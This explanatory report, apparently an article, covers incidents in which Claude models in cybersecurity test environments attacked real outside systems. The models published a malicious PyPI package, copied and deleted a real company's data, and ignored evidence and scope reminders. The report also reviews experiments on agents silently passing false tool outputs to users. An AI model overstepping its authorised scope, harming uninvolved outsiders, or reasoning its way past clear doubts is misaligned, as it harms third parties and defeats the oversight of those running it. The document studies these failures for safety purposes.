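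An outside company, Irregular, built the test environments. A misunderstanding between the two companies left some of the machines connected to the internet, and neither company noticed. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access and didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents within two days. A fourth was found in August, in a set of records the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

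| Model | What happened in the exercise | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | It took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one | It copied user data from the real company and deleted records |
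| Claude Mythos 5 | It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model entered a security company's live database |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | It broke into one company's system and downloaded files |

Each run involved a single copy of the model and lasted about 10 to 34 hours. None of the models tried to hide what it had done. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, and Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. Of the three organisations in the July report, the two that Anthropic had reached had not detected the intrusions.

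### The July account

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) The models had pursued only the task they were given. Because security exercises often include realistic details and the models had been told there was no internet, they could "arguably reasonably" treat whatever they found as part of the exercise.

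A false description of this kind is unusually hard to correct. A working public website should disprove the statement that there is no internet access, but an agent that accepts the statement will conclude that the website is a very good fake. More realistic surroundings will only make the agent think the simulation is better.

Mythos 5 raised the right doubt early on, reasoning that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed the doubt, partly because the systems around it gave the year as 2026, which was correct but which it took as proof that the environment was staged. A model's sense of the current year comes from its training data, so the error probably came from stale data inside the model. In one of Anthropic's later tests, a model argued that certificates dated 2026 must be fake because the real year was 2025.

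The July report still said that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour by going to such lengths, which included trying to obtain money to pay for a phone number. It said a human participant would probably have realised from those lengths that this was no longer an exercise. It described as encouraging the behaviour of the research model, the newest of the three, which had recognised that a company was real and stopped without being told to.

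### What changed Anthropic's view

By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had named two faults in the models, but still said that the false statement and the shared company name had contributed. The September assessment calls these faults biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

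Anthropic had based its July conclusion largely on what the models wrote while they worked. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic assumed it believed this. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims from this evidence. An agent with biased reasoning will write down a biased conclusion, so readers can't tell from its notes whether it reached the conclusion honestly.

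For the second report, researchers questioned the models partway through their runs, replayed the runs with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. One set of replays made July's findings much less encouraging. The researchers restarted the research model from the moment it recognised the real company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of these replays. If it had the same independent chance of backing off in every further ten actions, it would have needed about 120 actions to reach an even chance of stopping. Anthropic points out that the chances may not be independent, in which case the model might have carried on indefinitely.

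### Whether Mythos 5 could tell

Researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. They showed fresh copies of the model the tool results from its run, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probably real. During the run, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

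This comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because the fresh copies were asked a direct question and saw each output without the preceding context, so presumably without the false briefing. The direct question makes little difference, since even among the outputs on which the model expressed a view, it called only about 1.5% real. The missing briefing could matter much more.

Another test suggests that the briefing was not the whole cause. Researchers paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package around action 1,400. The briefing stayed the same throughout, so something else must have caused the fall, probably the growing record of the model's own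 work. The software twice replaced this record with a summary. Acknowledgements fell to almost nothing after the first summary but jumped to about 40% after the second.

The answers also depended on how the researchers asked, even when the facts were the same. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

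Anthropic also used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output indicated that they were real. This is weak evidence because the output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats it as inconclusive. The company found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

The research model made more effort to find out whether the internet was real, testing this at length. Some of the evidence, such as implausibly fast replies, did suggest that it was not. But the model labelled only 31% of the evidence as real, while a fresh copy labelled 66% as real. When researchers replayed the model's deliberation, it reached the same wrong conclusion, that the internet was not real, 75% of the time.

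### Replaying the runs with different evidence

In a replay, researchers restart a model from a chosen point in the record, change what it has just seen, and observe what it does next. If the replay lasts several steps, another AI model makes up the tool outputs, so nothing reaches the internet.

The researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from two points, one before the model had done anything harmful and one just before it committed to publishing the package. At the later point, stronger signs that the environment was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. At the earlier point, the share in which it acted outside the test environment was between 74% and 89%, whatever evidence the researchers supplied. In one replay, the model wrote that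 it was looking at either the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

Unambiguous information had a much larger effect. When the latest tool return included a statement that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route. In 22% of these replays, the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

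Researchers also tried a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Its effect faded quickly as the model took further turns:

| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model runs. Replays may exaggerate the problem in one respect, because they start from a record that can already contain bad behaviour, which the model may continue. But a real run also accumulates such a record.

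Opus 4.7 had made a different mistake. Asked whether its target was a real operating company, it said yes 89% of the time. Asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, and it usually guessed that the company had some arrangement with the organisers of the exercise. The researchers therefore varied both kinds of evidence:

| What the researchers added | Replays with any action against the company | Replays that went beyond reading data |
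|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The exact percentages are consistent with 48 replays per row, which would make the counts in the first column 33, 32, 11 and 0. The first two rows would then differ by one replay, but the drop in the third row is far too large to be chance.

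The right decision for Opus 4.7 depended on whether it had permission. Whether the company was real did not affect that decision, so better evidence on that point was useless. In replays of key moments, the model questioned its authorisation only 1.5% of the time. Yet when researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not.

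Having a legitimate way to stop helped the research model. In one set of replays, its instructions allowed it to end the exercise without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. It gave up every time within four turns of finding its target offline. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to give up, but the command for doing so failed, and it tried seven more times during the run.

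### How newer models compare

Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

This is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but not on earlier models. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22% in the same test, so Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than the low point of a steady trend. Anthropic warns against making fine-grained comparisons between models from these results, because they depend on details of the automated auditor that ran the scenes. The auditor also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

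A further difficulty is that in every harmful run, the model had correctly said that at least the people or the systems were fake. If the auditor's messages gave the simulation away, the model had good grounds for saying so. Attacking a target because it seems fake is still a poor policy for an agent that cannot reliably tell whether it is, as the four incidents showed.

### Training and biased reasoning

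Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning but found no definite cause. Mild forms, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, appeared in a few per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes. They became less common as training went on, so training did not seem to reward them directly.

Like the Moon lander's filter, which relied on an assumption that suited the plain it was designed for, Claude models may rely on one that suits their training. Many of Claude's training tasks use imitation websites, where "this is only a simulation" is correct. Anthropic suggests that this may bias its models towards the same conclusion whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used this conclusion to excuse reckless or dishonest behaviour, such as paying with a colleague's credit card.

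The most useful evidence comes from a comparison of two branches of training. Anthropic has a set of "alignment environments", which include tasks that it has made impossible and in which the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. It took a version of Mythos 5 from partway through training and trained one branch with more of these environments. A grading model then scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 in 60 simulated runs:

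- The starting version averaged about 5.2.
- The final Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1.
- The branch with more alignment environments averaged about 2.8.

Anthropic had produced one version of Mythos 5 with some early environments of this kind and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version without them. It now calls removing the environments a mistake and doubts that they caused much of the laziness.

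The comparison is encouraging but may not isolate their effect, because the released version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Biased reasoning can't fully explain the harm, because Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored worse than Mythos 5 on this scale but did much less damage in the simulated exercise.

### Independent evidence

Anthropic was investigating its own products, and it relied heavily on AI models to grade thousands of outputs, not all of which its staff could check. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. It has studied the Opus 4.6 incident only briefly, and says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

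Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to further records and to Anthropic's employees. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses a different document and was written without access to the incident records.

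Better outside evidence comes from a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that it had not told them to avoid using it. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs, out of 43 it made in total. Mythos 5 therefore acted against outsiders even when nobody had falsely told it that it had no internet access.

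The institute's researchers replayed the worst of these runs, in which Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer of a software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

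These results seem worse than Anthropic's, where one clear sentence always blocked the original route. The sentence's position may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put it in the latest tool return, while the institute put its additions in a summary from which the model could continue for up to 50 turns.

Newer Anthropic models did far better in the institute's own set of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, against 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But the newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement comes from that suspicion. Such figures also depend heavily on the scenario and on which actions count as harmful. Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 was 31%, compared with 1% here.

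Some outside commentators assign more responsibility to the testers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* calls the incidents a problem in the "evaluation supply chain" rather than four independent model failures. The incidents were not independent, since all four happened in environments that came from one supplier and had the same kind of fault. But that doesn't excuse the models, which responded quite differently to similar false briefings.

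### How far the false briefing excuses the models

An agent can reasonably start by trusting its instructions, but enough contrary evidence can outweigh that trust. Suppose a model is 99.9% sure of a briefing that says it is in a simulation, and each sign of the real internet is three times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent signs, the chance that the internet is real is about 69%. These numbers are invented, and real signs are not independent, because a simulator good enough to fake one website could fake others. Still, fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged most of the outputs the original copy had received to be real, and the original copy never ran a systematic test.

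The briefing also doesn't justify going ahead despite a small remaining doubt. In one follow-up exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1–2% or less when the researchers asked why it was going ahead. At 5%, continuing makes sense only if attacking a real target would be less than 19 times as bad as abandoning the exercise, and at 1%, less than 99 times as bad. Abandoning a test does very little harm, and a break-in harms people who never agreed to take part, so Mythos 5 should have stopped on its own estimate, and continuing was reckless even if that estimate was honest.

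The false statement about the internet is the weakest excuse for Mythos 5, which had the evidence, stated the danger and carried on. It is a stronger excuse for the research model, which at least investigated, and for the early Opus 4.6, which tried to quit. It is mostly irrelevant to Opus 4.7, which had identified the company it reached as real. Opus 4.7 has a different, partial excuse, because the testers had chosen a name that belonged to someone else and had set no limits on where to look.

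None of this reduces the testers' share of the blame. Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. A sealed environment protects outsiders from a reckless model as well as a misinformed one. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated, and so relied on the same false description of the environment as the model.

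Anthropic now asks testers to verify the network settings before every evaluation, confirm that each task can be solved and state what is in scope. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). The new wording is sensible because a claim is reference data and is wrong if the environment doesn't match it, while a prohibition still applies if someone leaves a connection open. The wording would not be enough by itself for a model like Mythos 5, which ignored a reminder of its scope after only three turns in 60% of replays. In a 30-hour run, an instruction given at the start would be hundreds of turns old by the time it mattered.

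## How often AI agents accept corrupted information: two experiments from 2026

Claude Mythos 5 ignored contrary evidence in long hacking exercises, but an agent can make a similar mistake with a single search result or calculation. Two experiments published in September 2026 measured how often agents accept a false tool return (a wrong answer from a search engine, program or other tool) when there is no error message. *Tools Fail* (2024) began this line of research by testing whether language models notice such "silent" errors.

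### Three tools and their altered answers

Yang and colleagues at Seoul National University tested 14 models on three kinds of task, each with its own tool. Each time, they took a correct tool output and changed only the part the answer depended on.

- With web search, agents answered 418 factual questions using search queries of their own. Another AI model rewrote the results to support a false answer.
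- With a sub-agent, they summarised three named documents. The sub-agent gave them a five-sentence summary of each, in which one main claim was false.
- With a code executor, they solved 300 one-step arithmetic problems by running short programs. The researchers multiplied every number that a program printed by a fixed factor.

The false answers ranged from plausible to absurd. For a question about who is chancellor of Germany, the plausible answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The absurd one was "11", the right answer to a different question. A third version used an invented name, Teslan Fengrave. In arithmetic, a plausible error gave a result between half and twice the correct one, while a large error changed it by a factor of 2 to 101. Half of the altered results also had the wrong sign.

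### Counting adoptions and overrides

The adoption rate is the share of runs exposed to the false content in which the agent's final answer uses it. For example, GPT-5.4-mini attempted the 418 search questions three times each, for a total of 1,254 runs. It received a plausible false answer in 887 of these and gave that answer to the user in 639, so its adoption rate was 639/887, or 72.0%. The rate excludes the 367 runs in which the false answer never reached it.

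Search tools exist to supply facts a model doesn't know, so adopting a false answer from one isn't always poor judgement. The override rate therefore covers only questions the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. GPT-5.4-mini's rate was 66.0%, so knowing the answer gave it little protection.

| Mean of 14 models | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
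| Correct without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
| Adoption of plausible errors | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Override by plausible errors | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Adoption of absurd or very large errors | 12.6% | None tested | 24.5% |

Agents adopted invented answers in 36.9% of search runs, about three times as often as unrelated ones. When the question is about a person, an invented name looks more like an answer than an unrelated value such as "11".

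Adoption rates varied widely between models. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the plausible calculation errors, while GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4%. All four GPT models could solve at least 85% of the problems unaided, yet each accepted false results in place of about half or more of its correct answers. Agents were best at resisting errors that are easy to see without a full calculation. They adopted 14.7% of plausible results with the wrong sign, compared with 56.3% of those with the right sign, and 13% of false additions, compared with 57% of false logarithms.

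The search figures come from a harder test than one in which an agent finds one bad page among several good ones. The researchers changed every result that bore on the question and removed the correct answer, so the whole web seemed to agree on a false one. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results. A person who found the same name on every page might also accept it.

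Yang and colleagues also ran 90 of the search questions on four frontier models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. The models adopted 49% to 59% of the plausible errors and had override rates of 33% to 40%. The sample is small, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

Errors also combine when one tool's answer feeds into another. In a further test, six models had to look up a literary fact, find the matching number in a table and use it in a calculation. They solved more than 98% of the problems when the tools returned correct answers. When both tools were corrupted, accuracy fell to 19.8% if the fact came from web search and to 26.2% if it came from a sub-agent. The agents adopted 62.6% of the false search facts and 52.7% of the false calculations that followed. If the two errors were independent, agents would avoid both about 18% of the time (0.374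 × 0.473), which is close to the 19.8% observed.

### Noticing an error and passing it on

In the search and code tasks, 25,659 final answers used false content and could be checked for a warning to the user. Only 1,085 of them (4.2%) had one. Muse-Glimmer-30B wrote two thirds of these warnings. Excluding that model's answers, the share was 1.5%.

The agents had not always missed the problem. Nearly every model made more calls to the code executor when its results were false, which suggests that something seemed wrong. Two Qwen models provide stronger evidence because their full reasoning is available. The table covers the runs in which they adopted a plausible but false calculation:

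| In these runs, the model | Qwen3-30B-Think | Qwen3-235B-Think |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned the result in its reasoning | 312 of 355 | 166 of 173 |
| Mentioned the right value in its reasoning | 259 of 355 | 111 of 173 |
| Warned the user | 0 of 355 | 12 of 173 |

Qwen3-30B-Think had written down the right number in 73% of these runs and never told the user about the conflict.

These counts leave out the runs in which a model rejected the false result, so they don't show that detecting the error is useless. Qwen3-235B-Think adopted only 19.2% of the plausible calculation errors, and it may have detected and rejected many of the rest. The pattern also may not hold for other models. GPT-5.4-mini questioned the result in only 4.1% of its readable reasoning, but OpenAI releases only a summary, which may omit doubts that appear in the full reasoning.

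The gap persists even when agents receive a warning that a number is wrong. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents how many records in a catalogue met certain conditions, and made the catalogue return a wrong count. A program tested each count with extra queries, for instance by checking that the records that met a condition and those that didn't added up to the total. Without a warning, seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. With a warning that the count had failed the test, they still did so in 70.1%, although their stated confidence fell to 0.43, from 1.00 on fault-free runs.

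Adding a line to the prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers after a warning to 18.2%. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from agents assuming they must supply a number. The prompts in the Seoul experiment may have encouraged the same assumption, because they required a final line containing the answer. The remedies Yang and colleagues tried only partly reduced adoption.

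Warnings had more effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model in the tests by Dip and colleagues. With warnings, its wrong answers fell from 89.4% to 11.3%. Its accuracy on fault-free tasks also fell, from 98.6% to 77.8%, so some of the improvement may come from the model answering less often in general.

### A number from a program and a number from a person

Yang and colleagues gave six models false information, presented either as a tool's output or as something the user had supplied. The source made little difference for facts and summaries. The models adopted false facts 75.4% of the time when they came from the search tool and 77.4% when they came from the user. For summaries, the rates were 39.0% from the sub-agent and 36.7% from the user. For arithmetic, the rates were 40.2% from the code executor and only 1.8% from the user.

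The most likely explanation is that models can do most of these sums themselves. If a user states a result, the model can calculate its own and compare the two. When the model uses a code executor, the executor does the calculation and the model may never produce its own result. A model can't calculate the name of a chancellor, so it can only check such facts against its memory, regardless of who or what supplies the answer.

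The instructions probably contributed. Agents with the code executor were told to use it to solve the problem, while agents given the no-tool instructions were told to solve it themselves. Yang and colleagues used the no-tool instructions when the user supplied search results, and may have done the same for arithmetic. The agents may also have trusted the program more because computers rarely multiply wrongly and people often do. The experiment can't separate these causes, because the two arrangements also differed in how many steps the model could take.

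Coding agents, by contrast, give their instruction files priority over the code they read through tools. This is compatible with the other finding, which concerns whose figures an agent accepts rather than whose instructions it follows. An operational agent gets most of its figures from databases and monitoring programs, and these models were least likely to recalculate figures that arrived in that form.

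### Correct tables, false returns

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested agents that analyse data. In their benchmark, ToxicBench, a tool reads a table correctly, but a program between the tool and the agent alters the result. The table is unchanged, so the agent can find the error by rechecking it.

In one task, an agent has to find the store with the highest revenue. The table shows Store B with $450,000, but the agent receives "Store A, $450,000". This would pass a plausibility check on the amount, because only the name is wrong. Other tasks scale a total up or down, swap the treatment and control groups of a trial, or supply an outdated definition of a column. For example, a column called "active" might once have counted visitors but now count buyers.

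The largest evaluation ran 118 tasks on a GPT model in three agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools:

| Framework | Success with correct returns | Success with false returns | Exposed runs that adopted the error unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 38% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 53% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 27% |

The success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, mostly because agents neither checked the false return nor expressed doubt about it. In LangGraph, the false return reached 86% of runs, and 38% of those is about 32% of all runs, which matches the fall of 32 points. Some alterations changed the wrong number, but excluding them moves the figures in the last column by less than 3 points.

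Agents checked outdated column definitions more often than most other errors. Averaged over nine combinations of model and framework, they checked in 67% of the runs with an outdated definition and recovered the right answer in 65%. In another third, they adopted the old definition without checking it or commenting on it. When the error was a swapped label, as with the two stores, they checked in only 21% of runs.

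### Checking, recovering and trying again

Tao and Yin count a check only if the agent takes a new action that produces relevant evidence, such as rereading the rows. Just writing "verified" doesn't count. They count a recovery only if the agent checks or points out a problem and then gives the right final answer. If an agent repeats its query, receives "Store A" again and reports that answer, it has checked but not recovered, and counting only checks would make it look careful.

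The same care is needed in judging instructions to verify. In the main tests, only the first relevant return was false. An agent that started again would therefore probably get correct data, whether or not anyone had told it to be suspicious. To separate the two effects, Tao and Yin compared verification prompts with a plain second attempt, in which the agent received the same task again without its first answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the 118 tasks each way:

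| Method | Success with false returns |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| Plain second attempt | 100% |
| Second attempt told to verify the first answer | 90% |
| Both attempts given a checklist, the second told to verify | 97% |

A plain second attempt did at least as well as the checklist, so the 8-point gain seen with the checklist is not evidence that the checklist itself helped. The low score for the instruction to verify is less certain. On 20 tasks, ten from these 118 and ten new, the automatic scorer gave that method 80%, but human graders gave it 100%.

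### When the check returns the same error

A retry helps only if it brings new evidence. Tao and Yin tested this with 24 questions about three public tables, on penguins, cars and bicycle hire. Each second stage began after an agent had already given a wrong answer based on a false return. The agent then either started afresh or reviewed its earlier work, and received a new result that was either correct or false in the same way:

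| Second stage | New result correct | New result false |
|---|---|---|
| Started afresh | 48 of 48 right | 0 of 48 right |
| Reviewed earlier work | 47 of 48 right | 0 of 48 right |

Agents could still have worked out the correct answer in the right-hand column. An agent given a false average could have queried the sum and the count, which the researchers had not altered, and divided the sum by the count. No agent successfully ran such a query.

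The first stage also showed that an experiment can overstate agents' resistance to corrupted data. The tool reported each result in three forms, once as a number and twice as text. Agents answered 20 of 24 questions correctly when the researchers altered only the number and left the text intact, but none when they altered all three forms.

In a larger set of 1,572 runs in which data returned later could also be false, Tao and Yin found 101 cases of agents adopting an error after checking. In 78 of them, every relevant check had returned false data. These agents erred mainly because their evidence was false, unlike the Qwen models that wrote down the right value but reported the wrong one.

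### How far the results apply to operations

The tasks in both experiments were short, and the agents only had to give an answer. ToxicBench's main tables had at most 12 rows. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on longer simulated jobs such as booking travel, with one fault in each run. Agents treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error message, compared with 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked properly.

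The wrong values did little lasting damage in that test. Agents left the simulated system in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, close to the 63.3% rate at which two fault-free runs matched each other. Kraishan points out that a wrong value that an agent only reads may change its report without changing its actions. The danger is greater when the next action depends on the value, as it does for a truck at a bridge. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), agents worked with real files and databases, and 6% to 26% of the runs with a fault ended in a confident wrong answer.

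The experiments also inserted errors far more often than they occur in practice. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a detector flagged 0.80% of 53,078 recorded responses from public tools. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because nobody confirmed every flag and the detector misses many errors. If 1% of search answers were false and agents adopted 68% of those, about 0.7% of their final answers would be wrong for this reason.

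When errors are rare, trusting the tool is often the right decision. Suppose that 1 search answer in 100 is false and that a model's memory is right 55% of the time, close to the average in the Seoul experiment. If the two disagree and one of them is right, the search is right about 99% of the time (0.99 × 0.45 against 0.01 × 0.55). For a fact the model is 99.9% sure of, such as Laika's flight, its memory is right about 91% of the time in the same situation. A good agent would therefore defer to the tool on most questions and keep its own answer on those it knows well. The tested agents drew this distinction poorly. Among questions they could answer unaided, false results overrode 53.9% of their answers about facts that never change and 56.1% about facts that change quickly. The lack of warnings is harder to excuse than the acceptance of false results, because mentioning a conflict takes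 almost no effort whichever source is right.

A more serious difference is that in real incidents the stored source is often wrong. ToxicBench represents one real kind of fault, since any program between the agent and the data can introduce an error. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) likewise warns that the underlying tool is not always to blame. But asking again would not have corrected the record for the Minab school or Hitomi's thruster table. The tests in which the check also returned false information are the better guide to such cases.

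Agents also accept false documentation. Dip and colleagues found that 11 of 15 public research databases returned a wrong but normal-looking result for at least one plausible mistake in a request. Some ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count up to 691 times too large. The researchers then gave agents documentation for nine databases with one filter name slightly wrong. The seven open models reported the correct count in 92.1% of runs with accurate documentation, but a wrong count in 89.8% of runs with the altered version. Sending every request twice still left 89.5% wrong, because the agents repeated the misnamed filter.

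The agents in the Seoul experiment could compare a tool's answer with their own knowledge. An operational agent has no memory of a particular bridge's weight limit, so it is more like the agents that Yang and colleagues asked about long stories, which had only a sub-agent's report to go on. Those agents adopted 94.7% of the false claims. But an operational agent may have a camera or another sensor that doesn't depend on the stored record. Neither experiment gave agents such a live observation, so neither shows how often they would stop for the sign at the bridge.

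## Training agents to question their inputs

Yang and colleagues measured how often agents pass on false tool returns, then tried to lower the rate. They retrained models, changed the models' instructions, labelled search results and altered the models' internal activity. For web search, adding one instruction reduced the rate about as much as the best retraining did, but agents still passed on most false answers.

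### Retraining on false search results

The researchers retrained three open models with methods that developers already use to turn a raw language model into an assistant.

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains a model to imitate examples of good behaviour. One version used 194 successful runs with correct search results, and another added 64 runs in which a model had resisted a false result.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** shows the model two responses to the same input and makes the preferred one more likely. Each of the 327 pairs contrasted resisting a false result with adopting it.
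- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** has the model write several answers to a question, scores them, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model earned a reward for a correct answer whether the search results were true or false.

The table gives the change in adoption of plausible false answers, then the change in accuracy with correct search results, both in percentage points. A good method would greatly reduce adoption of false answers and leave accuracy nearly unchanged.

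| Method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, correct results only | −1.2 / −1.2 | +12.1 / −11.0 | −6.1 / −7.2 |
| Fine-tuning, with examples of resistance | −4.5 / −2.2 | +9.7 / −8.9 | +4.4 / −3.6 |
| DPO | −4.7 / −1.7 | −1.4 / −0.7 | −1.1 / −0.2 |
| GRPO | −2.5 / −0.7 | +2.4 / +0.2 | +0.8 / 0.0 |

Only DPO lowered adoption of false answers in all three models. Its largest reduction was 4.7 points, in Qwen3-30B, but that model still adopted 78.4% of the false answers and its accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Adoption rose in two of the three models under GRPO, but all three GRPO changes are small enough to be due to chance.

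Fine-tuning harmed GPT-OSS-20B the most. All the training examples came from Qwen3-30B, so the other two models were learning to imitate a different model, which may explain part of the harm.

The design of the GRPO reward probably limited what the model could learn. The model wrote four answers to each question, and if all four adopted the false result, they scored zero and the model learned nothing from that question. If each answer independently had an 80% chance of adopting the false result, this would happen on 41% of questions. In most of the corrupted examples, the search results didn't contain the right answer, so the model could earn the reward only if it had already learned the fact. It received no reward for warning the user that something looked wrong.

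A few hundred examples is also very little training. When Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 with more tasks that rewarded accepting failure, it saw less biased reasoning, so larger efforts may achieve more.

### Instructions and labels

Yang and colleagues also tested three instructions, one at a time, on six models. They told the agent to compare a tool's answer with its own knowledge and the limits of the task ("compare"), to make one follow-up query of a different kind if the two conflicted ("verify"), or to state any competing claims in its answer ("disclose").

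| Added instruction | Adoption, web search | Adoption, sub-agent | Adoption, code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

When the tools returned correct results, the verify instruction didn't lower accuracy for any of them. On the code tasks, accuracy was 99.9% with the instruction and 99.8% without it. The compare instruction, however, led some agents to discount correct information. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct search results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%.

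The search figures in the table overstate the benefit, because the instructions also changed which questions exposed an agent to the false answer. GPT-5.4-mini's adoption seemed to fall by 16 points under the compare instruction, but it fell by only 3.1 points on questions where the model met the false answer both with and without the instruction. On such questions, across all six models, the compare instruction reduced search adoption by 5.3 points and the verify instruction by 4.0.

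Follow-up queries helped more with the code executor than with web search, where a second search usually found the same false answer. Within each problem, the code executor multiplied every number by the same factor, so an agent could have found the factor by running a program to print 1.

These instructions also depend on the agent knowing something that conflicts with the false answer. When agents summarised papers published after their training data ended, they adopted the false answer about as often with the verify instruction (58.3%) as without it (58.2%). Operational agents often lack such conflicting knowledge too.

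Other experiments also found only partial effects. *ToolGate* (2026) tested models that interpret images. When a tool falsely reported that a visible object was absent, the model's confidence that the object was there fell to 0.14, compared with 0.99 when the tool agreed with the image. A sceptical prompt raised it only to 0.46. Kraishan found that asking for a check after every tool call did not close the gap between how agents handled announced errors and how they handled plausible wrong values.

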